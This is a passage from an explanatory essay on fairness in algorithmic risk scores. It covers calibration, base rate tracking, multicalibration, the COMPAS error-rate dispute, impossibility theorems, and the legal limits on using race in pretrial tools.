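Eva doubts that fairness requires even this much. Hu sets out his example, in which an insurer's algorithm scores drivers by their credit record alone, giving 5% to those with good credit and 10% to those with bad credit. The four groups are equally large:

| | Score | Accident rate: young drivers | Accident rate: old drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good credit | 5% | 3.75% | 2.5% |
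| Bad credit | 10% | 3.75% | 5% |

The score means different things for the two age groups. Old drivers are safer than young drivers among those with a score of 5%, but more dangerous among those with a score of 10%. These differences cancel out across all drivers. Young and old drivers both have an average score of 7.5% and an accident rate of 3.75%, so Eva concludes that the algorithm favours neither age group and is fair to both.

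Hu disagrees with that intuition. An old driver with good credit pays too much compared with a young one, and undercharging old drivers with bad credit does not make up for that. The algorithm is also unfair to the young, because credit records don't predict their accidents. Young drivers with bad credit pay twice the rate of those with good credit for no statistical reason. Hu suspects that the algorithm looks acceptable only because the example gives it no other facts to use, whereas real insurers have plenty.

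Indiana's pretrial tool comes close to Eva's example. Average scores and overall arrest rates there were almost equal by race, but Black defendants were arrested more often than white defendants among those labeled "low" and less often among those labeled "high". By Eva's reasoning, neither group has a complaint because the errors roughly cancel out. But if courts jail people labeled "high", Black defendants with that label are jailed alongside riskier white defendants, and leniency towards other Black defendants labeled "low" does not help them.

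### Base rate tracking

In place of equal outcome rates at each score, Eva proposes a condition on averages. Eva (2024), in *Individual Fairness, Base Rate Tracking and the Lipschitz Condition*, states it as follows:

average score in A − average score in B = base rate in A − base rate in B

The idea behind **base rate tracking** is that a tool should treat groups differently only as much as they differ. In Eva's pretrial example, if women reoffended much less often than men, a tool that predicted similar rates for both would be plainly unfair to women. The drivers' scores pass because the groups have the same average score and the same outcome rate.

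Stewart, Eva and colleagues (2024) prove in *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds* that any tool calibrated within groups meets this condition. If the outcome rate at every score within a group equals that score, the group's average score equals its base rate. A tool that is not calibrated can also meet the condition. In their example, two of three Asian people and one of three Hispanic people have the outcome, and the tool gives each Asian person a score of 5/6 and each Hispanic person a score of 1/2. The average scores differ by 1/3, as do the base rates, so the tool meets the condition even though every score is too high by 1/6. It would not meet a version that compares ratios, because the average score is 1.25 times the base rate for the Asian group and 1.5 times for the Hispanic group. Eva leaves open which version is better.

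Scores can meet the weaker same-meaning condition or base rate tracking without meeting the other. The drivers' scores meet only base rate tracking. Only the weaker same-meaning condition holds in the invented court that printed 30% beside level 6, where the true rate was 50% in both groups. That mistake lowers group B's average score more, because 180 people in group B were at that level and only 40 in group A. The average scores become 19.2% in group A and 26.4% in group B, a difference of 7.2 percentage points, while the base rates differ by 10.

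Eva thinks that the same-meaning condition is not enough for fairness and that base rate tracking is at least necessary. In *Reevaluating COMPAS*, Crespo, Rando and colleagues adopt base rate tracking as a further test for COMPAS, which meets the same-meaning condition. Applying base rate tracking to a tool like the PSA would first require converting its levels into probabilities, because an average level cannot be compared with an arrest rate.

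Hu thinks base rate tracking has the same problem as calibration. Eva argues for it by saying it is unfair to treat white loan applicants as much less likely to default than Black applicants if the two groups default at similar rates. But lenders score applicants one at a time. If the complaint is that a white applicant and a Black applicant with the same chance of default got different scores, it rests on the assumption that racial default rates reveal each applicant's chance. If the complaint is only about the groups, it has the same limited force as the claim about averages.

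Base rate tracking is in one respect a much weaker safeguard than equal outcome rates at each score, because it checks only group averages. Swapping the scores of a group's safest and most dangerous members leaves its average unchanged, so a tool could rank the whole group in reverse order of risk and still pass. Eva can reply that a necessary condition need not rule out every fault, but a court that checked only averages would miss the gaps in Indiana.

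### Correcting scores for many groups at once

If checking race alone is too coarse, designers can check more groups. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) introduced **multicalibration** to do this. Designers list the groups to check, which may overlap, such as women, Black people, people under 25 and people with a pending charge. A tool is multicalibrated if, for nearly everyone in each listed group, the outcome rate at each score is within a small margin of the probability that the score represents.

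The algorithm looks for members of a listed group who share a score that differs from their outcome rate by more than the margin, then raises or lowers their score by the difference. It repeats this until no such gap remains. Each correction reduces the average squared distance between people's scores and their true probabilities. This distance cannot fall below zero, so the process has to end, and the corrected scores are about as accurate as the original ones or better.

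Hu's table shows how the algorithm would score Emily if the list contained the two sexes, the two races and the two ages. Everyone starts at 80%. The women's outcome rate is 67.5%, so the algorithm lowers their scores to that figure and raises the men's to 92.5%. With a margin of 3 percentage points, it then stops, leaving Emily at 67.5%, because the rates by race and by age among women are 65% or 70%, each 2.5 points from their new score. With a margin of 1 point, the algorithm can go on to adjust by race, which moves Emily to 65%, and then by age, which moves her to 70%.

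So her score still depends on someone's choices. A smaller margin or a longer list requires more data, and each listed group must be large enough for its outcome rates to be reliable. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues point out that protecting every subgroup would require essentially perfect predictions. Höltgen and Williamson's *On the Richness of Calibration* (2023) finds that any measure of calibration requires choosing how to group people and combine the errors. *Measuring multi-calibration* (2025) reports that tools are rarely perfectly calibrated for every group in practice, even on a fixed list, and proposes a way to measure how far a tool falls short.

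Multicalibration cannot correct for car ownership if nobody records who has a car, and it can correct scores by race only if each defendant's race is known. It also doesn't address unfair data, as Hébert-Johnson and colleagues stress, so a tool that is multicalibrated for arrest may still mislead judges about crime. In Hu's view, multicalibration makes predictions more accurate but helps give a person's score meaning only to the extent that the list of groups happens to include the right reference class for that person.

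### When two tools disagree

Roth and Tolbert are more optimistic, although they do not discuss Hu's argument by name. They accept that statistics cannot identify the right reference class for one person, but they argue that the problem shrinks when a tool scores many people, because large disagreements between tools reveal errors that someone can correct.

Suppose two tools both predict the right arrest rate for every group on a court's list, but one gives 1,000 people a 40% chance of arrest and the other gives the same people 20%. Those 1,000 people are themselves a group, and the court can count their arrests. Whatever their true rate is, at least one tool must be wrong by 10 points or more. If the rate is 35%, the designers raise the second tool's predictions for these people by 15 points and look for the next large disagreement. Each round makes at least one tool more accurate, so the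 process ends with two tools that rarely disagree by much.

Roth and Tolbert estimate that about 34,000 cases would be enough to make two reasonably accurate tools agree to within 5 points for 95% of people. This figure is rough because the formula behind it leaves out constant factors. Kentucky's study had 164,597 cases, several times that number, while Bernalillo County had 22,387 cases from seven years.

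This is a good answer to the worry that courts must choose arbitrarily between tools that contradict each other about large numbers of people. It is less helpful to a defendant like Emily, who may be among the 5% about whom the tools still disagree. Even if both tools give her a 70% chance, they may agree only because neither has a record of some fact, such as a new job or a sick child, that would change the estimate.

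## The rival demand for equal error rates

The best-known complaint about race and risk scores is that a tool may label people who would stay out of trouble as high risk more often in one racial group than in another. Equalizing these error rates usually means that a score no longer means the same thing for every group, so a court has to decide whether equal error rates or a consistent meaning matters more.

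### The COMPAS dispute

Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016) tested COMPAS in Broward County, Florida, for *Machine Bias*, an investigation for the news organisation ProPublica. They obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested there in 2013 and 2014 and checked who faced new charges over the next two years. In one of their examples, a Black woman of 18 who had tried to ride off on a child's bicycle scored 8 out of 10 and had no new charges. A white man of 41 with convictions for armed robbery scored 3 after a shoplifting arrest and later went to prison for breaking into a warehouse.

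Their main finding was that COMPAS made mistakes about equally often for both races, but of different kinds. They counted scores of 5 to 10 as high risk. Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, gives the error rates and some of the counts behind them. Combined with the group sizes that Chouldechova reports, they produce this table:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone scored | 3,696 | 2,454 |
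| Had a new arrest | 1,901 (51%) | 966 (39%) |
| Labelled high risk | 2,174 | 854 |
| New arrests among those labelled high risk | 63% | 59% |
| False positive rate | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% |

Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, replied that ProPublica had chosen the wrong measure. Among people with the same label, similar shares of Black and white defendants reoffended. The shares were also similar at individual scores. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) found that 61% of Black and 60% of white defendants with a score of 7 had a new arrest. Some critics also thought a cutoff of 5 was too low and preferred 8, but Chouldechova found large gaps in the error rates at that cutoff too.

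Castro points out in *Just Machines* that both sides were right about the facts but were dividing the same mistakes by different totals. COMPAS gave a "high risk" label to 805 Black defendants who had no new arrest. They made up 37% of the Black defendants with the label and 45% of all Black defendants with no new arrest. The 349 white defendants mislabelled in the same way made up 41% of the white defendants with the label and 23% of all white defendants with no new arrest. The label was therefore slightly more likely to be wrong for a white defendant, but among defendants with no new arrest, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have received it.

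### Why a tool can rarely meet both demands

Chouldechova worked out how the two measures are related. For a group of *N* people with base rate *p*, let PPV (positive predictive value) be the outcome rate among those labelled high risk, and let FPR and FNR be the false positive and false negative rates.

1. In the group, *pN* people have the outcome. The label catches a share 1 − FNR of them, so there are *pN*(1 − FNR) correct labels.
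2. Correct and wrong labels are in the proportion PPV to 1 − PPV, so there are *pN*(1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones.
3. The false positive rate is the number of wrong labels divided by the (1 − *p*)*N* people without the outcome.

The *N* cancels, which leaves

FPR = [*p*/(1 − *p*)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR)

Suppose a high-risk label has a PPV of 60% and a false negative rate of 40% in two groups of 1,000 people each, with base rates of 50% and 30%. In the first group, 500 people have the outcome, and 300 of them are labeled high risk. So are 200 of the 500 people without the outcome, a false positive rate of 40%. In the second group, 180 of the 300 people with the outcome are labeled high risk, as are 120 of the 700 without it, a false positive rate of 17%.

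A court could lower the higher false positive rate to 17%, but the PPV or the false negative rate in that group would then have to change. If the PPV stayed at 60%, the label would miss 74% of the people in that group who have the outcome, compared with 40% in the other. If the false negative rate stayed at 40%, the PPV would have to rise to 78%, so "high risk" would mean a 78% chance of the outcome in one group and a 60% chance in the other. When base rates differ, all three figures can match across the groups only if everyone labeled high risk has the outcome.

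In Broward County, the odds of a new arrest were 1.06 for Black defendants and 0.65 for white defendants. With the same positive predictive value and false negative rate for both groups, COMPAS would still have had a false positive rate 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. The actual rate was 1.9 times as high, so unequal base rates account for much of the gap but not all.

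Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a related theorem that applies to scores without a cutoff. A tool can meet three conditions at once only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have the same base rate: calibration within groups, the same average score across groups for people who have the outcome, and the same average score across groups for people who do not.

The reason takes only a few lines. Let *x* be the average score of people without the outcome and *y* the average score of people with it. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, so

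(1 − *p*)*x* + *py* = *p*, or (1 − *p*)*x* = *p*(1 − *y*)

If two groups have the same *x* and *y* but different values of *p*, the equation can hold for both only when *x* is 0 and *y* is 1. Everyone with the outcome then scores 100%, and everyone else scores zero.

The invented court with groups A and B shows the conflict. Its scores are calibrated, and the base rates are 20% in group A and 30% in group B. People with no new arrest have an average score of 18.5% in group A and 27.5% in group B. People with a new arrest average 25.9% in group A and 35.9% in group B.

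### How large the gaps must be

These theorems are about exact equality, which real tools do not achieve anyway. A court might hope to come close on every measure at once. Elzayn and Goldin derive an equation for how close it can come. It covers any tool whose scores match the outcome rates of the two groups taken together, even if they do not match within each group:

gap in meaning + gap in errors = mean squared error × (B's share of people with the outcome − B's share of people without it)

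The gap in meaning is an overall measure of how far the groups' outcome rates differ at each score. The gap in errors combines in the same way the differences between the groups' average scores, taken separately among people with the outcome and people without it. The mean squared error measures inaccuracy as the average squared difference between a person's score and what happened, counted as 1 if the outcome occurred and 0 otherwise.

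In the invented court, the mean squared error is 0.170. Group B makes up 60% of the people with a new arrest and 46.7% of the people without one, so the gap in meaning and the gap in errors must add up to 0.170 × 0.133, or about 0.023. Each score means the same thing in both groups, so the gap in errors is the full 0.023. A tool with the same mean squared error but no gap in errors would need a gap in meaning of 0.023. Halving the mean squared error would halve the total.

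Elzayn and Goldin tested this on the COMPAS data. As they gave their models more information, the models became more accurate and the total shrank, as the equation predicts. Techniques for making a model fairer tended to reduce one gap by enlarging another, and those that made the model less accurate enlarged the total. But opposite gaps still cancel out, so the total can be small even when the gaps are large, and a court cannot use the equation to decide which gap is worse.

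The conflict depends partly on treating outcomes as yes or no. For outcomes measured on a continuous scale, Elzayn and Goldin construct an example in which both gaps are zero even though the groups differ and the predictions are imperfect. This result is little help to courts because they predict yes-or-no outcomes, namely whether someone will miss a hearing or be arrested again.

### Belief and action

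The case for equal error rates starts with the people who would have caused no harm. Chouldechova considers a policy that gives a heavier penalty to everyone labelled high risk. Among people who do not reoffend, the difference in average penalty between two groups is the extra penalty multiplied by the gap in their false positive rates. If the label had added 30 days in jail in Broward County, defendants with no new arrest would have spent an average of 13.5 extra days in jail if they were Black and 7 if they were white.

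In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, Hellman (2020) argues that the same-meaning condition is the wrong kind of measure to set against equal error rates. When a score means the same thing for everyone, a judge knows how confident to be in it without knowing a person's race. But this concerns what the judge should believe, while fairness usually concerns how people are treated, and a score can meet the condition without ensuring fair treatment.

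In one of Hellman's examples, a mother finds a bat in the house where her baby sleeps. The doctor thinks it very unlikely that the baby has rabies but recommends the injections anyway, because untreated rabies is fatal. In another, a juror is 75% sure that John punched Bill. She should acquit John in a criminal trial but find him liable in a civil one, which requires only that he probably did it. Her belief is the same in both trials, but the right verdict differs because a mistake has different consequences in each.

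A third example applies this to groups. A professor sets an exam that measures women's knowledge more accurately than men's, so a grade means something different for each sex. Hellman thinks this alone does not show that the exam is unfair to men, because it might give them better grades than they deserve. Well-prepared men may be unable to stand out from unprepared men with the same grade, but well-prepared women with that grade would have the same problem.

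The reply is that belief guides action. Once the law sets a standard of proof, the juror's 75% belief determines whether the evidence meets it. The doctor's choice also depends on what she believes, since she would not order injections for a baby she knew had been nowhere near a bat. The same is true of a judge deciding who must wear an electronic monitor. If a mistake would do equal harm in two defendants' cases, the judge's beliefs about their risk should determine whether to treat them alike.

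Another of Hellman's cases supports this reply. She imagines a court that convicts white defendants only if their guilt is beyond reasonable doubt, but convicts Black defendants if they are probably guilty, and she has no doubt that this is unequal treatment by race. According to the equal-treatment argument, a judge does something similar by applying one cutoff to a score that means different things for different racial groups. Hellman accepts that accurate beliefs often matter for decisions, and that a score that is less accurate for one group could be unfair. Her exam example is still useful because it shows that a score that overstates a group's risk is worse for its members than one that understates it. Knowing only that the score's meaning differs between groups isn't enough to tell whose risk it overstates.

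### A gap in errors as a warning

Hellman compares the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate in each group, rather than asking for equal false positive rates, because that ratio can reflect how a decision-maker weighs the two mistakes. The English jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Airport screeners make the opposite choice and search many harmless travellers to avoid missing one attacker.

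In Broward County, COMPAS's false positive rate was 1.6 times its false negative rate for Black defendants, but half its false negative rate for white defendants. It looks as if wrongly labeling someone "high risk" counted as a minor error when the defendant was Black and a serious one when the defendant was white.

Hellman warns that this appearance is misleading. A court applying the same standard of proof would free far more people if police arrested the first 100 they met on the street than if they arrested only strong suspects. The ratio of wrongful convictions to wrongful acquittals would change, even though no one cared more or less about convicting the innocent. Similarly, a group with more high-risk members will have more people labeled high risk at any cutoff, both correctly and incorrectly.

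Hellman therefore treats an unequal ratio as a reason for suspicion, mainly when one of the groups has suffered past mistreatment. The difference in base rates that produces the unequal ratio may come from biased arrest data, in which case someone should spend money on checking the data. Or the data may be accurate but reflect an earlier wrong. If people who were abused as children reoffend more often, a parole board that counts the abuse against them makes them suffer again for what someone else did to them. She calls this compounding injustice.

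Both worries are serious, but the ratio is a poor test for either. Groups with different base rates will usually have different ratios even if the data are perfect and nobody has been wronged. The ratio can also fail to reveal biased data. Uneven policing can make two groups' arrest rates equal even though they offend at different rates. If the groups also have the same distribution of scores among people who are arrested and among people who aren't, every error rate calculated from arrests will match. Victim surveys are a more direct test of arrest data, and a history of worse schools or heavier policing is a reason for caution whatever the ratio is.

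### Filbert's complaint

Long argues that unequal false positive rates are not unfair in themselves. He imagines a course with two discussion sections of 30 students. In section 1, 20 papers deserve an A and 10 deserve a B. In section 2, the numbers are reversed. The grader makes mistakes, but a B is correct 80% of the time in both sections:

| | Section 1 | Section 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers given a B | 10 | 20 |
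| Of these, papers that deserved an A | 2 | 4 |
| All papers that deserved an A | 20 | 10 |
| Share of A papers given a B | 10% | 40% |

Filbert, a student in section 2, wrote an A paper and got a B. He complains that A students in his section were four times as likely to suffer this mistake. Long thinks he has a fair complaint about his grade but not about his section, because the grader used the same procedure in both and moving to section 1 would not have helped him. The general argument is:

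1. A higher false positive rate in a group does not give its members a reason to wish they belonged to another group.
2. If a difference between groups gives nobody such a reason, nobody can complain that it makes the procedure unfair to their group.
3. If nobody has such a complaint, the difference is not enough to make the procedure unfair to the group.
4. So unequal false positive rates are not enough to make a procedure unfair to a group.

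The example is less clear than Long suggests. Only the B grade means the same thing in both sections. An A is correct for 18 of 20 papers in section 1 but for 6 of 10 in section 2. Filbert could also reply that if the A papers in the two sections were equally good, a grader who read them all the same way would have misjudged about the same share of each. Error rates of 10% and 40% would then suggest that the grader had been harsher on his section. Long's first premise depends on the further assumption that the A papers in section 2 were harder to tell from B papers.

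That assumption is easier to defend for a points checklist like the PSA, which gives any two people with the same record the same score, whatever their race. If false positive rates differ, it is because, among people who avoid a new arrest, a larger share of one group have records like those of people who are rearrested. There is also no hidden fact to get wrong, as there is when someone judges the quality of a paper. Hellman acknowledges that it is unclear what counts as a mistake when a score predicts the future. Someone given a 40% risk of arrest who is not arrested may well have had a 40% risk.

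Long's other main argument is that equalising false positive rates would sometimes require absurd decisions. Suppose a county gives cash to people at high risk of arrest, to help them stay out of trouble. If Black defendants had a higher base rate, the county would have to set a higher cutoff for them to equalise the false positive rates. It would then refuse money to some Black defendants while giving it to white defendants with the same risk. The same adjustment looks attractive when the label leads to detention, but Long thinks that is because Black defendants already suffer other disadvantages in court.

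He also explains why the demand seems natural. If an organiser knew exactly which 150 people were short enough for a caving trip but had to turn away 30 of them, fairness would require giving each of the 150, man or woman, the same 20% chance of exclusion. Requiring equal false positive rates seems to apply the same rule to defendants. But a court does not know which defendants would stay out of trouble, and if it did, it would have no reason to detain any of them.

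Long allows that false positives can do more harm where they are concentrated. If a neighbourhood already has many harmless people in jail, each further detention may hurt families and employers there more, which could justify a higher cutoff for its residents. A court would have to show this greater harm, which could also justify a higher cutoff for a group with a low base rate.

### One rule, different spreads of risk

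As the coin example showed, error rates can differ under the same rule even when two groups have the same base rate. Corbett-Davies and colleagues show this with two simulated populations that have the same average risk, but one has more people at the high end of the risk range.

In a simpler case, each group has 1,000 people and the cutoff for "high risk" is 30%. Everyone in group E has a 20% risk. In group F, half the people have a 4% risk and half have a 36% risk, so both groups have a base rate of 20%. Nobody in group E is labeled high risk, so its false positive rate is zero. In group F, 500 people are labeled high risk, and 320 of them have no new arrest. Group F has 800 people with no new arrest in total, so its false positive rate is 40%, although the scores are accurate and the cutoff is the same for everyone.

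A calibrated tool with a single cutoff usually gives the group with the higher base rate the higher false positive rate. Long writes that this always happens, but if everyone in group E had a 25% risk instead, group E would have the higher base rate and still no false positives.

A court's error rates can also improve for bad reasons. In the invented court, the false positive rate was 21% in group A and 52% in group B, where 364 of the 700 people with no further arrest had been labelled high risk. Suppose police began arresting another 1,000 people from group B on flimsy grounds, all of whom scored at level 1, and 900 of them had no further arrest. The false positive rate in group B would fall to 364 out of 1,600, or 23%. The gap between the groups would almost vanish, even though nobody's label had changed and police had arrested 1,000 more people.

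### What equal error rates would cost

To equalise false positive rates, a court generally has to use different cutoffs for different races, which means detaining some people in one group while releasing more dangerous people in the other. Corbett-Davies and colleagues estimated the effect with data on 3,377 Black and white defendants in Broward County. They built their own model, which left out race, to predict the risk of arrest for a violent crime within two years, and compared rules that would each detain 30% of defendants.

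The rule that prevented the most violent crime used one cutoff for everyone. Under the best rule with equal false positive rates, 14% of the people detained would have been released under the single cutoff. An equal number of riskier people went free in their place, and released defendants committed an estimated 7% more violent crime. Under a rule that detained the same share of each race, those figures were 17% and 9%.

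The single cutoff also had drawbacks. It detained 40% of Black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Among people who had no violent arrest in the two years, it detained 32% of Black defendants and 14% of white defendants.

The 7% estimate is a proportional increase in violent crime by released defendants, so the number of extra victims depends on how common such crime is. The study simplifies by treating all violent crimes as equally bad and detention as equally harmful to everyone, and by ignoring long-term effects. It also follows people for two years, much longer than most cases last. The increase might be different in a court that detained far fewer people.

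Cofone and Khern-am-nuai challenge the idea that making a model fairer must make it worse at predicting crime. When they forced a model to label equal shares of Black and other defendants high risk, its accuracy at predicting rearrest fell by 31% for Black defendants and by 4.5% for the rest. Requiring equal error rates gave similar results. But they consider rearrest a biased measure of crime, so they argue that a model that predicts rearrest less accurately might predict crime better.

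This is a good objection to estimates based on all arrests, which include arrests for drug offences. It is weaker against the 7% figure, which is based only on arrests for violent crime. National victim surveys suggest that those arrests track offending fairly closely for Black and white people. Biased arrest data would also undermine the case for equal error rates, because a false positive in these studies is a person with no recorded arrest, who may still have committed a crime.

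Cofone and Khern-am-nuai also cite research showing that several models can usually predict an outcome equally well, so a court might find one that labels fewer Black defendants high risk without losing accuracy. Courts should look for such models, but Elzayn and Goldin's equation limits what they can find. If two models have the same mean squared error and both match overall outcome rates, the overall gap in errors and the gap in meaning add up to the same total for each model. The model with the smaller overall gap in errors must therefore have the larger gap in meaning.

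Scholars also disagree about whose losses count. Aziz Huq, a law professor who co-wrote the Broward County study, would judge a tool by whether it does racial minorities more good than harm overall, including people who might become victims of crime. About half of violent incidents in the United States involve a victim and an offender of the same race, so some of the extra violence would harm the group that equal error rates are meant to protect. Hellman replies that a benefit to other members of a group cannot make up for unfair treatment of the people a tool scores. An exam that wrongly gave low grades to well-prepared men would not become fair to men just because other men, who never took it, faced less competition for jobs. Her reply succeeds only if the unequal errors are unfair to begin with. If Long is right that they are not, the only thing to weigh against the extra victims is the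 greater harm that detention may do to some groups.

Greater accuracy would reduce the conflict whichever side is right. Hellman proposes using race to help choose which other factors a tool considers, which she believes U.S. law sometimes permits.

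## What can be done when a score means different things

Suppose another court releases 200 people from each group with a score of 4, and 60 from group A (30%) and 40 from group B (20%) are arrested again. At a score of 5, the rates are 38% and 28%. The court wants "high risk" to mean at least a 25% chance of a new arrest, and people with that label must wear an electronic monitor.

If the court ignores race, it sees only the combined arrest rate at level 4, which is 100 out of 400, or 25%. It therefore labels all 400 people high risk, including the 200 in group B, whose arrest rate is below the court's standard. This result depends on how many people from each group pass through the court. If level 4 had 300 people from group B instead of 200, the combined rate would be 24% and nobody at that level would be labeled high risk, although group A's rate would still be above the standard.

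### Using each group's own rate

The simplest remedy is to tell judges both rates. A judge would see that a score of 4 means 30% for group A and 20% for group B, then consider which group the defendant belongs to. This openly invites judges to take race into account, which is what Pleiss and colleagues wanted a calibrated tool to prevent. Judges may also respond to the rates differently, so whether someone in group B wears a monitor could depend on the judge.

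Recalibrating the score moves the adjustment for race into the software. For two people with the same original score, the report shows 30% for the person from group A and 20% for the person from group B, and the judge compares each figure with the 25% threshold. The judge does not need to know the defendant's race, and may not realise that it affected the figure.

With separate cutoffs, the report shows a 4 for both groups, but "high risk" begins at level 4 for group A and at level 5 for group B. These cutoffs apply one standard of risk to everyone, unlike cutoffs chosen to equalise error rates. A judge who sees the same score labelled differently for each group may still think the court has a double standard.

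If judges follow the 25% standard, all three remedies have the same effect at level 4. The 200 people in group B no longer wear monitors, and 160 of them would not have been arrested again. The public loses whatever protection the monitors gave against the other 40. Nobody in group A is better or worse off, but everyone at level 4 who wears a monitor now belongs to group A. If the court had started from the combined rate of 24%, the same remedies would have put monitors on 200 people in group A who had none.

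### Changing the factors or the points

The gap may have a cause that the score leaves out. Suppose that people at level 4 without a steady address have a 35% chance of a new arrest and those with one have a 10% chance, whatever their group. In group A, 160 of the 200 people have no steady address, compared with 80 of the 200 in group B. This produces the rates of 30% and 20%. A tool that asked about housing could tell these people apart without knowing anyone's race:

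| Rule at level 4 | Labelled in A | Labelled in B | New arrests among those labelled | Labelled despite a 10% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label everyone | 200 | 200 | 100 of 400 (25%) | 40 in A, 120 in B |
| Recalibrate by race | 200 | 0 | 60 of 200 (30%) | 40 in A |
| Add housing | 160 | 80 | 84 of 240 (35%) | None |

Adding housing gives the judge a more accurate score with the same meaning for both groups. The people worse off than under recalibration by race are the 80 in group B without a steady address, who would have to wear monitors. Staff would also have to interview defendants, which the PSA does not require, and the court would restrict some people's freedom because they are homeless.

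Dropping a factor can narrow the gap between groups if the factor adds too many points for one of them. Corbett-Davies and colleagues, whom Hellman cites in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, report that designers commonly exclude factors that predict differently by race. Everyone with the dropped factor then gets a lower score, which corrects the scores of people for whom it predicted little but understates the risk of people for whom it predicted a lot.

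A county can also refit the tool by using its own cases to choose the points again. This can help if points based on national data fit the county badly. But a refit that leaves out race mostly reflects the largest group. If only one person in ten at level 4 came from group B, the combined rate would be 29%, which is almost right for group A but 9 percentage points too high for group B.

### Counting race against someone

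None of these changes will fully work if the same fact predicts differently in each group, and nothing else in the records explains why, as with prior convictions in the earlier example. A tool that ignores race has to give two people with the same record the same score, so the score will be wrong for at least one group. Hellman borrows an example from Joshua Kroll and colleagues, in which a social network treats unusual names as a sign of fake profiles. The rule works fairly well for European names, but it wrongly flags many Native Americans, whose cultures often value unique names. It would make fewer mistakes if it accounted for the culture each name came from.

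The moral objection to using race in this way is easiest to see with two people who have identical records:

1. Without race, both would score 4 and be treated alike.
2. After recalibration, the person from group A gets 30% and the person from group B gets 20%.
3. Only the person from group A wears a monitor, and the only difference between them is race.
4. Neither chose their race, and neither is responsible for other people's arrests.
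5. So the court counts the first person's race against them.

A defender of recalibration can reply that ignoring race also burdens people for what others did. Under the original rule, group B's members wore monitors only because group A's arrests raised the combined rate. This is true, but recalibration changes who is monitored by mistake. In the housing example, 40 people with a 10% risk still wear monitors, all of them in group A, while people in group B with the same record, housing and risk do not.

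Suppose Pennington County recalibrated its failure-to-appear scale by race and required anyone with at least a 35% chance of missing court to wear a monitor. Every Native American defendant would have to wear one, because their rate of missed court dates was about 38% or higher at every level. Only white defendants at levels 5 and 6 would have to, which is about 23% of white defendants in the study.

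The objection changes if arrest data overstate one group's risk. Suppose 40% of people at level 4 in both groups commit a crime, but police arrest three-quarters of the offenders in group A and half of those in group B. The arrest rates are again 30% and 20%, but level 4 on the original score already means the same chance of committing a crime in both groups. Recalibrating the score to match arrests would make people in group A wear monitors because police had watched them more closely.

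A tool can also use race to correct for a distorted criminal record. Purves and Davis, in *Should Algorithms that Predict Recidivism Have Access to Race?*, imagine a Black and a white defendant who each have two convictions for drug possession and 6 points from other factors. "High risk" begins at 10 points. To allow for heavier drug policing of Black people, the tool adds 1 point per conviction for the Black defendant and 2 for the white defendant. Their totals are 8 and 10, so only the white defendant is labelled high risk.

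The court would be using race to decide how much a conviction reveals about past conduct, without assuming that members of either race are more dangerous. The white defendant can still complain that a Black defendant with the same record would not have received the label. The strength of the court's answer depends on how good its evidence is that police treated the groups differently. That evidence is fairly strong for drug arrests, but victim surveys give much less support for a similar correction to arrests for serious violence. Refitting the tool to predict arrests would not make the right correction, because the same policing would affect the new arrests.

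### Equal labels, partly by lottery

Even when a score is calibrated within each group, a label can have different outcome rates, such as the 36% in group A and 39% in group B in the earlier court with six levels. Benger and Ligett (2026), in *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores*, present a method for closing this gap. It equalises the outcome rate among people with the label, *p*, and the rate among people without it, *q*. In each group,

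base rate = share labelled × *p* + (1 − share labelled) × *q*

The method finds the pairs of *p* and *q* that every group's scores can produce, then chooses the best one for a stated goal, such as making the fewest mistakes. To reach that pair, a court may have to use a lottery to decide which people at a given score level get the label.

In the six-level court, both groups can have a new-arrest rate of 39.3% among people labeled high risk and 16% among everyone else. Group B has these rates if the court labels everyone at level 4 or above. Group A has a base rate of 20%, so to match them the court must label (20 − 16) ÷ (39.3 − 16), or about 17%, of the group's 1,000 members. It labels all 120 people at levels 5 and 6, then draws lots to choose 51 of the 140 at level 4. About 67 of these 171 people have a new arrest (39%), as do 133 of the 829 without the label (16%).

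People labelled high risk now have the same outcome rate in both groups, but people with the same risk are treated differently. Everyone at level 4 has a 30% risk, yet all 220 people from group B at that level are labelled high risk, while 89 of the 140 from group A are not. The gap in false positive rates also widens, because group A's rate falls from 21% to 13% while group B's stays at 52%.

Benger and Ligett tried their method on COMPAS data, treating the combined arrest rate at each score as correct for both races. The most accurate rule used a cutoff of 5 for Black defendants. No cutoff alone worked for white defendants, so the rule had to label some of them at random. The share of correct predictions fell from 66.3% to 65.6%.

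The method requires a score with a limited number of levels, calibrated for each group, and everyone's group to be known. The court with rates of 30% and 20% at level 4 would therefore have to recalibrate by race first. Small calibration errors have a limited effect, since the gap in either outcome rate can be at most twice the largest error. But with each additional group, there are fewer pairs of rates that all groups can reach, and sometimes there are none.

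### What the law allows

Several of these remedies would face serious legal obstacles in the United States. The Constitution's Equal Protection Clause applies to state and local governments, including their courts. If a government treats people differently by race, even with good intentions, judges normally apply **strict scrutiny**. The government must show that it has a compelling interest and that its use of race is narrowly tailored to that interest.

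Hellman agrees with the common view that separate cutoffs by race would probably fail strict scrutiny. But she argues that a tool may be able to use race to decide which other factors count, for example by considering unstable housing only for white defendants if it predicts little for Black defendants. She calls these separate "tracks", and relies on two kinds of cases in which courts did not apply strict scrutiny:

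- In 2000, a federal court in Texas allowed the census to ask about race, because collecting information differs from using it. Hellman infers that a racial classification must affect people fairly directly to trigger strict scrutiny.
- A federal appeals court allowed police in Oneonta, New York, to search for a Black suspect because a victim had described the attacker as Black. Hellman infers that the police relied on a generalisation about witnesses, not one about Black people.

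Hellman argues that separate tracks affect defendants only remotely and use a generalisation about housing as evidence. She cautions that the Supreme Court has not ruled on either kind of case.

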